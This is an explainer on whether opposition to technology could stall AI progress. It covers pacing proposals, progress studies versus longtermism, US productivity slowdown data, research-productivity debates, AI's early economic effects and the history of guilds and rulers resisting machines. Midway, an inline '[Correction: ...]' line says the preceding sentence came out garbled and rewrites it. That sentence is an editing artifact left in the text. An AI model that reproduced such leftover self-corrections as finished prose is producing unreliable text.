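# Opposition to technology, stagnation and the pace of AI progress

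## What the concern is and who is arguing

Artificial intelligence (AI) could bring cures for diseases, faster economic growth and protection from other dangers, but some writers fear that opposition to it will prevent this. Some opponents expect to lose their jobs, some object to the data centres, and some think advanced AI could kill everyone. Many people who work on AI safety think that AI systems are becoming more capable faster than anyone can make them safe, and that somebody therefore has to manage the pace.

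The same person can hold both worries. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also asks the industry to slow down. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of AI, now stresses the possible benefits as well. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that a well-behaved superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task, could cure ageing, help to avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. Both men are forecasting, and the size of the promised benefit is disputed.

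### Loss, delay and diversion

Warnings that opposition could "stop" AI often conflate three outcomes: permanent loss, in which nobody ever builds the technology; delay, in which somebody builds it later than they otherwise would have; and diversion, in which the work goes ahead in another place, in other hands or for another purpose. Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers. The second of these is diversion rather than permanent loss, because an authoritarian government would still build the technology.

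Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, under a treaty with no end date. Anyone who says that such a ban would permanently deprive humanity of AI has to show that it would bind every country able to build AI, and that no later government would repeal it. A hostile opinion poll or a cancelled project is very weak evidence for that. As Bostrom points out, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves seem to want superintelligence after a very long wait.

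The death of Amodei's father illustrates the harm of delay. A cure that arrives years late still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards, but it comes too late for those who died in the meantime. Measuring that harm requires knowing how long the delay lasted and how many people died during it, as well as some reason to think opponents caused it rather than the difficulty of the science. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day covers all causes, so it is closer to an upper limit on the daily deaths from delay than to an estimate of them.

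Opposition to AI in one country could divert development to another. Suppose American companies stop training new models, and a laboratory under an authoritarian government trains an equivalent one a year later. Patients may get new drugs almost on time, but a different government controls the system. Assessing this concern requires evidence about whether rivals have the chips and researchers to build such a system, and what they would do with it. Figures from the country where the opposition took place could make it look as if development had stopped completely.

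The fears also conflict. The more easily AI work can move to other countries, the harder it is for opposition in any one country to end it. A writer can't consistently predict both that regulation will stop AI from ever being built and that China will build it instead.

For a single patient, though, a delayed cure can be the same as no cure. How much this matters depends partly on whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, while an impersonal view also counts possible future people whose existence depends on our choices. If a ban delayed a cure for ageing by fifty years, that would be a disaster on the person-affecting view, because most adults now alive would miss the cure. On the impersonal view, fifty years is a short wait if civilisation might last for millions, and the priority is to avoid an existential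 catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Giving up advanced technology for good might also be such a catastrophe.

### Living standards before and after industrialisation

People who fear the end of progress usually start from economic history. For most of history, better technology did little to raise ordinary people's standard of living. In *From Ye Olde Stagnation to Modern Growth in England*, the economist Guillaume Vandenbroucke (2023) explains why this was so in medieval and early modern England. If farmers get a better plough, the same field feeds more people, so the population grows and each person eventually has less land to work. Output per head can end up higher or lower, depending on the size of the technical improvement. Before industrialisation, improvements were rarely large enough to keep output per head higher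 for long.

Holland's income per head peaked in the 1590s, during its Golden Age, and then made no meaningful gain for almost two centuries. Historians disagree about England, where some find slow gains well before 1750 and others find none that survived population growth. The record for the world as a whole is less controversial. GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), a database of national incomes that economists at the University of Groningen maintain, shows pockets of growth before 1820 and a general acceleration only afterwards. Even in Britain, the first industrial country, income per head grew only about 0.48 per cent a year between 1700 and 1870. At that rate income takes roughly 145 years to double, compared with 35 years at the 2 per cent that people in rich countries later regarded as normal.

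Economists attribute sustained growth of this kind largely to productivity, the output produced from given inputs. They usually use total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, as a proxy for technological progress. Stagnation is a long period in which technology and productivity grow slowly or not at all.

Economic growth is recent and took a long time to start, so perhaps people could lose it. But it has also continued for two hundred years despite machine-breakers, revolutions and world wars, so perhaps it can continue without protection.

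### The positions

The entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the economist Tyler Cowen proposed "progress studies" in a 2019 article in *The Atlantic*. By progress they meant the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that have raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They complain that no broad intellectual movement studies how progress works or tries to speed it up, in the extract on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress* (2019). Such a movement has since formed. Jason Crawford, a former software engineer, founded the Roots of Progress Institute to promote what he calls a culture of progress. Breakthrough Journal's *Abundance Between 2026 and 2028* (2026) describes progress studies as one strand of the wider "abundance" movement for more housing, energy and infrastructure. Crawford thinks that progress has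 slowed over the past fifty years or so and that public attitudes are a big cause. He is fairly moderate on AI. He wants companies to test models before release and monitor them afterwards, but he opposes licences for chips or training runs, and any agency that would have to approve a system as "proven safe".

Accelerationists go further and want AI to develop as fast as possible. Their best-known text is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, quotes his claim that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that preventable deaths of this kind are a form of murder. Those who call themselves effective accelerationists stress the benefits to humanity. The "tech right", whose figures include the former White House adviser David Sacks, puts more weight on beating China, according to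 Texas Public Radio's guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing*. Andreessen's moral argument holds only if AI would save those lives and would not kill a comparable number of other people. He also believes that the upward spiral of innovation has continued for centuries despite constant hostility, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that hostility is so dangerous.

Longtermists hold that our effects on the far future matter enormously, so they prioritize preventing existential catastrophe. Many belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* is the standard statement of longtermism. Longtermists are mostly friendly to technology, but they want protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones, a policy known as differential technological development.

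Senator Bernie Sanders has called for an immediate pause in AI development until scientists have set clear safety rules, along with a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly bring doom, would also prohibit research into better AI algorithms. Amodei's proposal, pacing, is milder. Companies would keep training models but slow the growth in capabilities so that safety work can keep up. This makes sense only if extra time lowers the danger; otherwise, the delay would lead to deaths without making AI any safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) accordingly rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with fixed odds.

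Other critics think that enthusiasts and doomsayers both exaggerate what AI can do. The linguist Emily Bender complains, according to Prospect magazine, that journalists defer to industry insiders from both camps and ignore other expertise. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, worries that rules written for an imagined future will neglect the companies that hold power now. Another group describes AI as a "normal technology" that is powerful but will neither save nor destroy the world. If AI proves as capable as its builders expect, the charge of exaggeration will be wrong, but Stilgoe's point about corporate power will be stronger.

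Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaigning group, raises a narrower doubt about whether AI could cure cancer at all. His mother died of the disease in 2018. In the group's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, he describes the accelerationists' idea of an "invisible graveyard" of people whom faster progress would have saved, then asks whether AI could deliver the cure. If it could not, those cancer deaths could not be blamed on slower AI progress.

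### Progress studies and longtermism compared

Progress studies and longtermism agree on so much that it is easy to see where they differ. Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared them in *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (2021), a post on an effective altruist forum, and Crawford replied that it described his own side well. According to Daniel, both sides regard the Industrial Revolution as a huge and underrated gain for human well-being. Longtermists would add the Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb to the list of turning points, since these gave humanity the means to destroy itself. They accept that permanent stagnation would be an existential risk, but they worry more about engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

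Part of the disagreement depends on how long civilisation will last. Suppose it has 500 years left. Output would double about 21 times at 3 per cent annual growth and about 14 times at 2 per cent, making the faster-growing civilisation roughly a hundred times richer by the end. Anyone who expects 500 years should therefore care a great deal about the growth rate. But growth at such rates cannot continue for many thousands of years, because the energy and matter within reach are limited. If civilisation could last for billions of years, faster growth now only means reaching that limit slightly sooner, which matters less than even a tiny change in the probability of surviving that long. Cowen has suggested, half in jest, that we have 700 or 800 years left.

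Crawford hopes civilisation will last for billions of years, and he objects on other grounds. He cares more about actual people than possible ones, distrusts calculations that multiply a tiny probability by a vast number of future lives, and suspects that the best way to reduce the risks may be to speed up and acquire more knowledge and wealth. Daniel's arithmetic about physical limits looks sound to me, but it does not settle whether speeding up would reduce the risks, which is a question about cause and effect.

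[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "Daniel's point about physical limits looks sound, but it does not answer the suspicion about speed, which is a claim about cause and effect."]

They also differ over how easily progress can be stopped. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, an exchange of letters with *Asterisk* editor Clara Collier, Crawford says that effective altruists treat progress as almost unstoppable, so that pushing against it as hard as they can might buy a decade or two. He sees it as fragile, because most inventive periods in history soon died out, and on that view the same push looks reckless rather than prudent. The letters do not settle which view is right. Collier argues that if society can steer technology, it need not choose between more progress and less, and could favour vaccines over tools for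 making bioweapons. Crawford agrees in principle, but objects that few people say which technologies to favour in a given field, and that without such detail the idea turns into general calls to slow down.

The last difference is over method. Crawford's side tends to refuse to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, arguing that there are too many unknowns. Collier also doubts such estimates, because they lump extinction together with milder outcomes. But she thinks refusing outright goes too far, because it implies that nobody can say anything useful about where AI is heading over the next few decades.

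Few of the people named here fit neatly into one camp. Rao argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) that a slower pace is the quicker route, with the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, supports independent evaluation of AI models but opposes limits that the leading laboratories negotiate among themselves, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes the person-affecting view and mostly favours moving quickly. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström counts the paper as accelerationism, a position he calls "abhorrent". Bostrom, however, told critics on the forum LessWrong that the person-affecting view is only one component of a plausible ethics and not his considered position.

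### What the dispute turns on

- Has technological progress really slowed, and if so, did hostility to technology help to slow it? Crawford's case for worrying about public opinion leans on the answer.
- When new machines threatened people's livelihoods in the past, did resistance stop the machines, and what did it take?
- What did it cost when opponents stalled a technology that worked, such as nuclear power or Golden Rice, a rice that engineers modified to supply vitamin A?
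- How much has opposition slowed AI so far, and how much has it only moved the work elsewhere?
- Could a halt become permanent, as Bostrom warned in 2023 that it might?
- What does delay cost people alive now, and does that cost still weigh much once future generations count?
- Does faster development raise the total risk of catastrophe, or shorten the time that humanity spends exposed to it?
- Can anyone tell protective technologies from dangerous ones early enough to build the protective ones first?
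- Would the slowdowns that Amodei and others proposed in 2026 buy useful safety work, or mainly hand the lead to whoever declined to join?

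## Whether technological progress has slowed, and why

Measured technological progress in the United States has been slower since about 1970 than it was in the fifty years before. Economists mostly accept the figures, but they disagree about how well the figures measure technology and whether the slowdown came from people's choices or would have happened anyway.

The standard account is *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) by Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University. Gordon estimated total factor productivity (TFP) back to 1890:

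| Period | Growth of US TFP, per cent a year |
| --- | --- |
| 1890–1920 | 0.46 |
| 1920–1970 | 1.89 |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57 |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03 |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40 |

Productivity would double in about 37 years at its 1920–1970 growth rate, but would take more than 170 years at its 2004–2014 rate. Growth in labour productivity, or output per hour worked, has also slowed. It was about 1.5 per cent a year in the 2010s, roughly half the rate of 1995–2004 (Syverson 2026, *Understanding AI and Productivity*).

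Gordon attributes the slowdown to the end of one great wave of inventions. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, modern chemicals and the telephone arrived within a few decades of each other after 1870, and by 1970 they had spread through nearly every American home and factory. Gains such as no longer having to carry water into the house could happen only once. Computers brought a smaller wave, visible in the table between 1994 and 2004. Gordon expects slow growth to continue, partly because the population is ageing and levels of schooling have stopped rising quickly.

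Tyler Cowen gives a similar but more hopeful account in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He argues that Americans had grown rich on "low-hanging fruit": free land, bright children who had not yet been educated, and big inventions that had not yet been exploited. By the 1970s they had used up most of it. He thinks new sources of easy growth will eventually appear.

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal, complains that software has improved enormously while transport, energy and construction have improved much less. Jon Askonas, a political scientist, quotes Thiel's best-known line in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice* (2023): "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters." The 140 characters are the old limit on a Twitter message.

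### What the productivity figures miss

Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. It reflects recessions and oil shocks as well as new technology, so TFP can fall even while technology improves. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that US TFP fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982. In those same years the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16 per cent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years.

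That is a good reason to distrust the figure for any single decade, but a weaker reason to dismiss a gap that has lasted, with one interruption, for more than a generation, because recessions and oil shocks are temporary. Guzey and colleagues do have a longer example in Italy, where TFP was 5 per cent lower in 2019 than in 1970 although real income per head had doubled. Economists often attribute the fall in TFP to capital and workers stuck in badly run firms, which would be a failure of institutions more than of invention.

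National accounts also leave out much of the benefit of free digital goods such as search engines, social media and chatbots, because they mostly count what people pay for, as RAND researchers explain. If statisticians treat an improved phone as merely a more expensive one, they overstate inflation and understate growth. Wikipedia may even have lowered measured output. *Encyclopaedia Britannica* stopped printing in 2012, so its sales dropped out of GDP, while Wikipedia, with more than 60 times as many articles, has almost no revenue to replace them.

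Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if the value GDP leaves out has grown a lot. If output per hour had kept growing at 3 per cent a year through the 2010s instead of 1.5, output would have been about 16 per cent higher by the end of the decade, or about $13,000 a year for every American adult. Guzey and colleagues imagine a user who gets $500 a month of value from Google Search, or $6,000 a year. But they chose that number for illustration, and people already had Google in 2004, so only the increase in its value since then could count towards the $13,000. GDP also never recorded the full benefit of antibiotics or indoor toilets, and Gordon thinks those older omissions were larger.

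How severe the slowdown looks also depends on the start date. The years after 1970 look like a collapse if growth is measured from 1920, but closer to a return to normal if it is measured from 1890, in which case the mid-twentieth century is the period that needs explaining. Guzey and colleagues add that US TFP rose by about the same amount each year between 1950 and 2014. Constant gains produce a falling percentage growth rate, since an index that gains one point a year grows at 1 per cent when it stands at 100 and at half a per cent when it reaches 200. Economists prefer percentages because incomes have compounded for two centuries, and pessimists fear the end of that compounding.

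The slowdown is probably real, then, though unmeasured goods may make it smaller than Gordon's table implies.

### Regulation and fear, or the limits of nature

According to the economist Lynne Kiesling's *Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation* (Knowledge Problem, 2024), Thiel blames the slowdown on societies choosing safety, regulation and risk avoidance over the rewards of bold invention. Askonas adds the bureaucratisation of science and the decline of meritocracy as possible causes. The main evidence offered is the contrast between software and everything else. Anyone could launch a website without asking permission, whereas building an aircraft or making a drug requires years of approvals.

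J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who worked on nanotechnology, makes the most detailed case of this kind in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018). He found that mid-century science fiction's predictions mostly came true if they needed little energy, such as pocket communicators, and mostly failed if they needed a lot, such as flying cars and space travel for ordinary people. Energy use per American rose for generations, then levelled off in the 1970s. Hall blames regulators, lawsuits that crippled the makers of small aircraft, public funding that rewards established scientists, and a culture that came to see energy use as a sin. His main example is nuclear power.

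The energy scholar Vaclav Smil explains slow progress without blaming anyone. He regards the rapid advances of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries as a historical anomaly and slow change as normal. Each big shift in fuel, from wood to coal and from coal to oil, took 50 to 60 years. If replacing mines, engines and pipelines takes that long, a slow rollout is little evidence of opposition. Smil can be too cautious, though. In 2014 he predicted that natural gas would need another decade or two to overtake coal in American electricity, and Kiesling notes that it happened near the short end of that range. She doubts that technology has stagnated at all, but she agrees with Thiel that policy and social attitudes are the main limits on progress.

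Much of the institutional case depends on claims about what would have happened otherwise. Askonas argues that if governments had banned leaded petrol in the 1920s, cars would have been more expensive and dirtier, and aviation would have arrived decades later. He may be right about the engines, but engineers might have found a substitute sooner if they had been forced to. The calculation should also include the harm lead does to children.

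Timing gives Thiel and Hall some support. In 1970, the United States set up its Environmental Protection Agency and began to require environmental reviews of federal projects, just as productivity growth slowed. But productivity growth also slowed in other rich countries with different regulators, and the oil shocks of the 1970s are an obvious alternative explanation. Growth in US TFP nearly doubled between 1994 and 2004, although Congress had not repealed the environmental laws. Thiel could reply that the revival came from computing, the one field regulators had left alone. That is a fair answer, but it also means that hostility to reactors and aircraft did not prevent a decade of fast overall growth.

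### How much harder ideas have become to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, offer a cause that has nothing to do with hostility. Their model is a single equation:

growth of ideas = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts ideas in units such that a steady flow of them produces steady percentage growth. It counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. If research productivity were constant, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. If the number of researchers rises many times over and growth stays the same, research productivity must have fallen by the same multiple.

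Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is the clearest example. That doubling amounts to steady growth of 35 per cent a year with continuous compounding. Between 1971 and 2014 the growth rate stayed the same while the number of researchers increased 18-fold. Research productivity, meaning the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level. It declined by nearly 7 per cent a year, halving about every ten years.

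For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure ideas by TFP growth. Research effort rose about 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth fell by a bit less than half, so research productivity, the ratio of growth to effort, fell 41-fold. They calculate that the country now has to double its research effort every 13 years, or raise it by about 5.3 per cent a year, to keep growth constant. The actual increase averaged about 4.3 per cent. Over seventy years, a shortfall of one percentage point a year cuts the growth rate roughly in half.

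Opposition to technology could still be part of the explanation, because it can lower measured research productivity, which is growth divided by the number of researchers. If regulators demand larger clinical trials, a drug company needs more staff for each new drug, and its research productivity falls even though the chemistry is no harder than before.

Comparing chips with medicine helps to separate the two causes. No regulator limits how many transistors a company may put on a chip, yet research productivity there fell 18-fold. Medicine is far more heavily regulated, and its estimated falls range from 1.2-fold to about 25-fold across heart disease and various cancers. The comparison is rough, because Bloom and colleagues measure medical research by years of life saved and over a different period, but medicine is not clearly worse. Opposition may explain a good part of the trouble in particular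 industries, but it is unlikely to explain the general fall in research productivity.

*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short post on the Progress Forum, allows for both causes. Ideas get harder to find, but people get better at finding them, with more researchers and better tools, and growth depends on the balance. The post treats that balance as only a partial explanation of growth over the past fifty years. Over the very long run, growth has sped up, even though people presumably found the easiest ideas first.

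Guzey and colleagues object that the result of the calculation depends on what counts as one idea. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity would have *risen* about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because chips were gaining transistors 1,155,546 times faster with 18 times the researchers. Bloom and colleagues also switch definitions between cases, using percentages for chips and years of life for medicine.

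Guzey and colleagues also show how the 18-fold figure might shrink. Counting only semiconductor research reduces it to 8-fold, an adjustment Bloom and colleagues make themselves. The critics then assume that half of that research was for other devices, that the most talented people had left for software, and that old firms had become sluggish. On those assumptions, ideas for better chips would have become twice as easy to find. The critics don't believe this result, and say it is extremely unlikely that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant. Their objection weakens the claim that ideas became harder to find more than it weakens the finding that each doubling took more research.

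Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper would refer to whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, which is the question that matters for living standards.

A newer challenge comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which compared American firms' research spending, patents and growth over more than four decades. Patents per unit of research rose. Firms that patented more still grew faster, and that relationship stayed fairly steady, but the growth that firms achieved apart from their patents declined. Patents are an imperfect measure, since a company can file more of them for smaller inventions, although the 2025 version of the paper reported little sign of a general decline in high-quality patenting. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder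 to sell. If so, the slowdown comes from difficulty in bringing inventions to market, which regulation, weak competition or saturated markets could explain.

### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Growth could also end because there are too few people to sustain it. Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the work on research productivity, starts from the same premise in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022): people produce ideas, and ideas produce growth. Most models of this kind assume a constant or growing population. But Jones reports that women have 1.8 children on average in the United States and 1.7 in high-income countries as a group, below the rate of about 2.1 that a population needs to replace itself without immigration.

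Simple arithmetic shows how a shrinking population could end growth in living standards. Suppose living standards are growing at 2 per cent a year, the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, and each person goes on contributing as much to the growth rate as before. Growth then falls to 1.98 per cent next year, about 1.96 per cent the year after, and so on towards zero. Living standards rise roughly sevenfold over centuries and then level off. If ideas also get harder to find, the ceiling is lower. With a stable population but otherwise the same assumptions as in the first case, growth would continue at 2 per cent a year indefinitely.

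Jones calls the good outcome, in which population and living standards both keep growing, the Expanding Cosmos. He calls the bad one the Empty Planet, after a 2019 book. In his standard model, where nobody opposes technology, the Empty Planet ends with living standards that stagnate "for a population that vanishes". A society that knows the right policy can still end up there if it adopts the policy too late.

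Jones's accounts of past growth support the same conclusion. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, on For Our Posterity, highlights Jones's estimate that about 1.7 percentage points of America's 2 per cent annual growth since the 1950s came from temporary sources, such as increases in years of schooling and in the share of workers doing research, neither of which can rise for ever. Jones mentions two developments that could offset this. More people could become researchers, since many women and many talented people in China and India never had the chance, and AI might augment or replace researchers.

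Fertility forecasts a century ahead are unreliable, and birth rates could recover. But if a shrinking population produces fewer new ideas, a world with no hostility to technology could still stagnate. This gives people who fear stagnation a particular reason to want AI, because software that does research would let the number of new ideas grow without more people.

### Whether AI is ending the slowdown

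AI is already producing ideas, including one that had been hard to find. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that the first version of the proof ran to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, and that Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

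Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks a broader measure called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that would take people far longer and found that capabilities were still improving fast. Models did better at coding, where a computer can check the result, than at tasks that depend on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

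Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in ordinary research. His best evidence is OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which reports that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March 2026. The 46 per cent rate implies a horizon of two or three hours. The agents succeeded at monitoring training runs 79 per cent of the time, but at writing code to run finished models only 25 per cent of the time. Naam may well be right about how much AI can do now, but the success rate still doubled in seven months.

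AI is speeding up research most clearly at the companies that build it. METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that scores for the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. The two numbers cover different periods, and people are bad at judging their own productivity, but one would expect such a gap if faster individual work runs into limits elsewhere. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

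In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the accompanying stock market boom. Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, based these estimates on the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. Data-centre spending had risen 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about a percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. The gains come from extra demand, like the demand from building a railway before any train runs, and are not technological progress in Gordon's sense. Furman sees some signs that AI is also making workers more productive, but calls them "debatable and not large".

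Productivity has picked up. Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), reports that in July 2026 Furman put the growth of output per hour since the end of 2019 at 2.1 per cent a year and guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point in total over that period. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Feng that the gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity (TFP), and that TFP was falling on the data for 2026. Carollo, Crane and two colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also judge AI's effect on productivity so far to be small. They think the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread, but they expect large and lasting effects from AI later.

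Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford believes the takeoff has started. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that he thinks productivity growth doubled in 2025. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives an early estimate of 1.9 per cent for that year, just under the long-run average. Brynjolfsson has bet Gordon that growth in output per hour at private non-farm businesses will average more than 1.8 per cent a year from 2020 to 2029. He is ahead on Furman's figure. But if the Federal Reserve economists are right about when the improvement began, he could win the bet without AI having contributed much.

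New technologies normally take some time to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the computer boom showed up in them about eight years later. Brynjolfsson describes a "J-curve", in which firms lose productivity while they learn a new technology and gain it afterwards. Furman sees this happening now with AI. Some firms are paying people to work out how to use it and have gained little, most have not seriously adopted it, and perhaps a tenth have made large gains. He expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 per cent a year, far below the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Even so, a rise of one percentage point would undo most of the slowdown since 2004.

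Whether AI can deliver more than that depends partly on what caused the slowdown. If Bloom and colleagues are right, the economy is short of research effort, which millions of AI researchers would supply. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes an alternative raised by Fort and colleagues, in which the shortage is elsewhere. In that case, AI would produce inventions faster than firms could turn them into growth, and rules and resistance to new products would matter more than they do today. For example, a drug company with ten times as many promising molecules would still have to find patients for its trials.

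## How people who stood to lose have resisted new machines

A machine can make a country richer and still ruin the people whose work it replaces. Suppose a new loom saves a million families £1 a year each on cloth and costs 5,000 weavers £100 a year each. The families gain £1 million in total and the weavers lose £500,000, so the country is £500,000 a year better off. But hardly any family will petition Parliament over £1, whereas a weaver about to lose most of his income may march, strike or break the loom. The weavers also know each other, and may already belong to a guild or a club.

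The families could in principle compensate the weavers and still keep half the gain. In *The Political Economy of Technological Change* (1997), the economic historian Joel Mokyr explains why this seldom happens. Somebody would have to identify the losers and measure their losses, compensation might discourage them from looking for other work, and each person who gained would rather let the others pay. Skilled workers also have more reason to fight than mill owners do, because a weaver of fifty can't buy new skills the way an owner can buy a steam engine to replace an obsolete water wheel, as many in Lancashire did.

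Losers turn to politics because the market gives them no way to vote against a machine. They can refuse to buy what it makes, but they can't stop anyone else from buying it. Mokyr writes a society's decision about a new technique as a weighted mixture:

G = a × G_M + β × G_D + (1 − a − β) × G_V

Here G_M is the market's decision, G_D is the decision of a smaller body, such as a parliament, a court or a mob, and G_V is the result of a popular vote. The weights can stand for the share of cases that each one decides. If *a* equals 1, the decision depends on profit alone. Opponents therefore often try to reduce *a*, for instance by demanding that new techniques require a licence.

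Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, argues that resistance to new technology is more likely to succeed when the people who stand to lose have valuable skills at stake and live close together, but that the authorities' attitude is crucial.

Calestous Juma, who taught at Harvard, argues in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016) that people also fight losses they only expect, and defend ways of life as well as incomes. In one of his cases, American dairy farmers feared that margarine would lower the price of butter, but much of the public argument was about health and fraud. Congress taxed margarine in 1886 and did not repeal the federal taxes until 1950.

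### Guilds and rulers

Guilds, the associations that controlled skilled trades in many European towns, gave people who stood to lose from new machines an organisation and often the backing of the law. In 1561 a Nuremberg coppersmith invented an improved lathe. The city council, influenced by the metal turners' guild, made him promise not to sell it outside his own craft, and then threatened to imprison anyone who sold one.

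People who had introduced one new machine could later oppose another, too. Scribes' guilds fought the printing press in the 1460s and soon lost, perhaps because scribes could find other work as clerks. The printers then formed guilds of their own. In 1772 the master printers of Basel used the law to stop Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts.

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey says guild resistance was one reason the Industrial Revolution came so late. He argues that rulers long sided with angry craftsmen because they feared unrest, and that British governments changed sides when foreign competition began to worry them more. The historian Sheilagh Ogilvie is even harsher about guilds and rejects the idea that they served the common good, according to Inquisitive Biologist's *Book review* of her *The European Guilds*. But guilds also passed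 technical knowledge between generations, as Mokyr accepts, so a town without them might have had fewer skilled inventors as well as fewer obstacles. Mokyr remarks in Research Money's *Resistance is futile, or is it?* that Britain's guilds were too weak to keep out the new machines, which fits Frey's argument.

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) offers an explanation for why a ruler might reject a technology that makes the country richer, even though he could tax the proceeds. In the model, a ruler can adopt a new technology at no cost, and it raises output. But it also causes upheaval and enriches his rivals, which makes him easier to overthrow. He may therefore block it, because nobody can credibly promise to compensate him once he has lost power.

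In an invented example, a dynasty collects 100 a year and has a 5 per cent chance of falling in any given year, so it can expect to last 20 years and collect 2,000. Railways would raise its income to 110 a year. If they also doubled the risk to 10 per cent, the dynasty could expect to last only ten years and collect 1,100, so it would do better to ban them. If the risk stayed at 5 per cent, it could expect to collect 2,200 and should build them. A ruler with strong competitors should build them too, because the public would replace him if he refused. The rulers who block technology are therefore those who have the power to stop it but are insecure enough to fear that it would bring them down.

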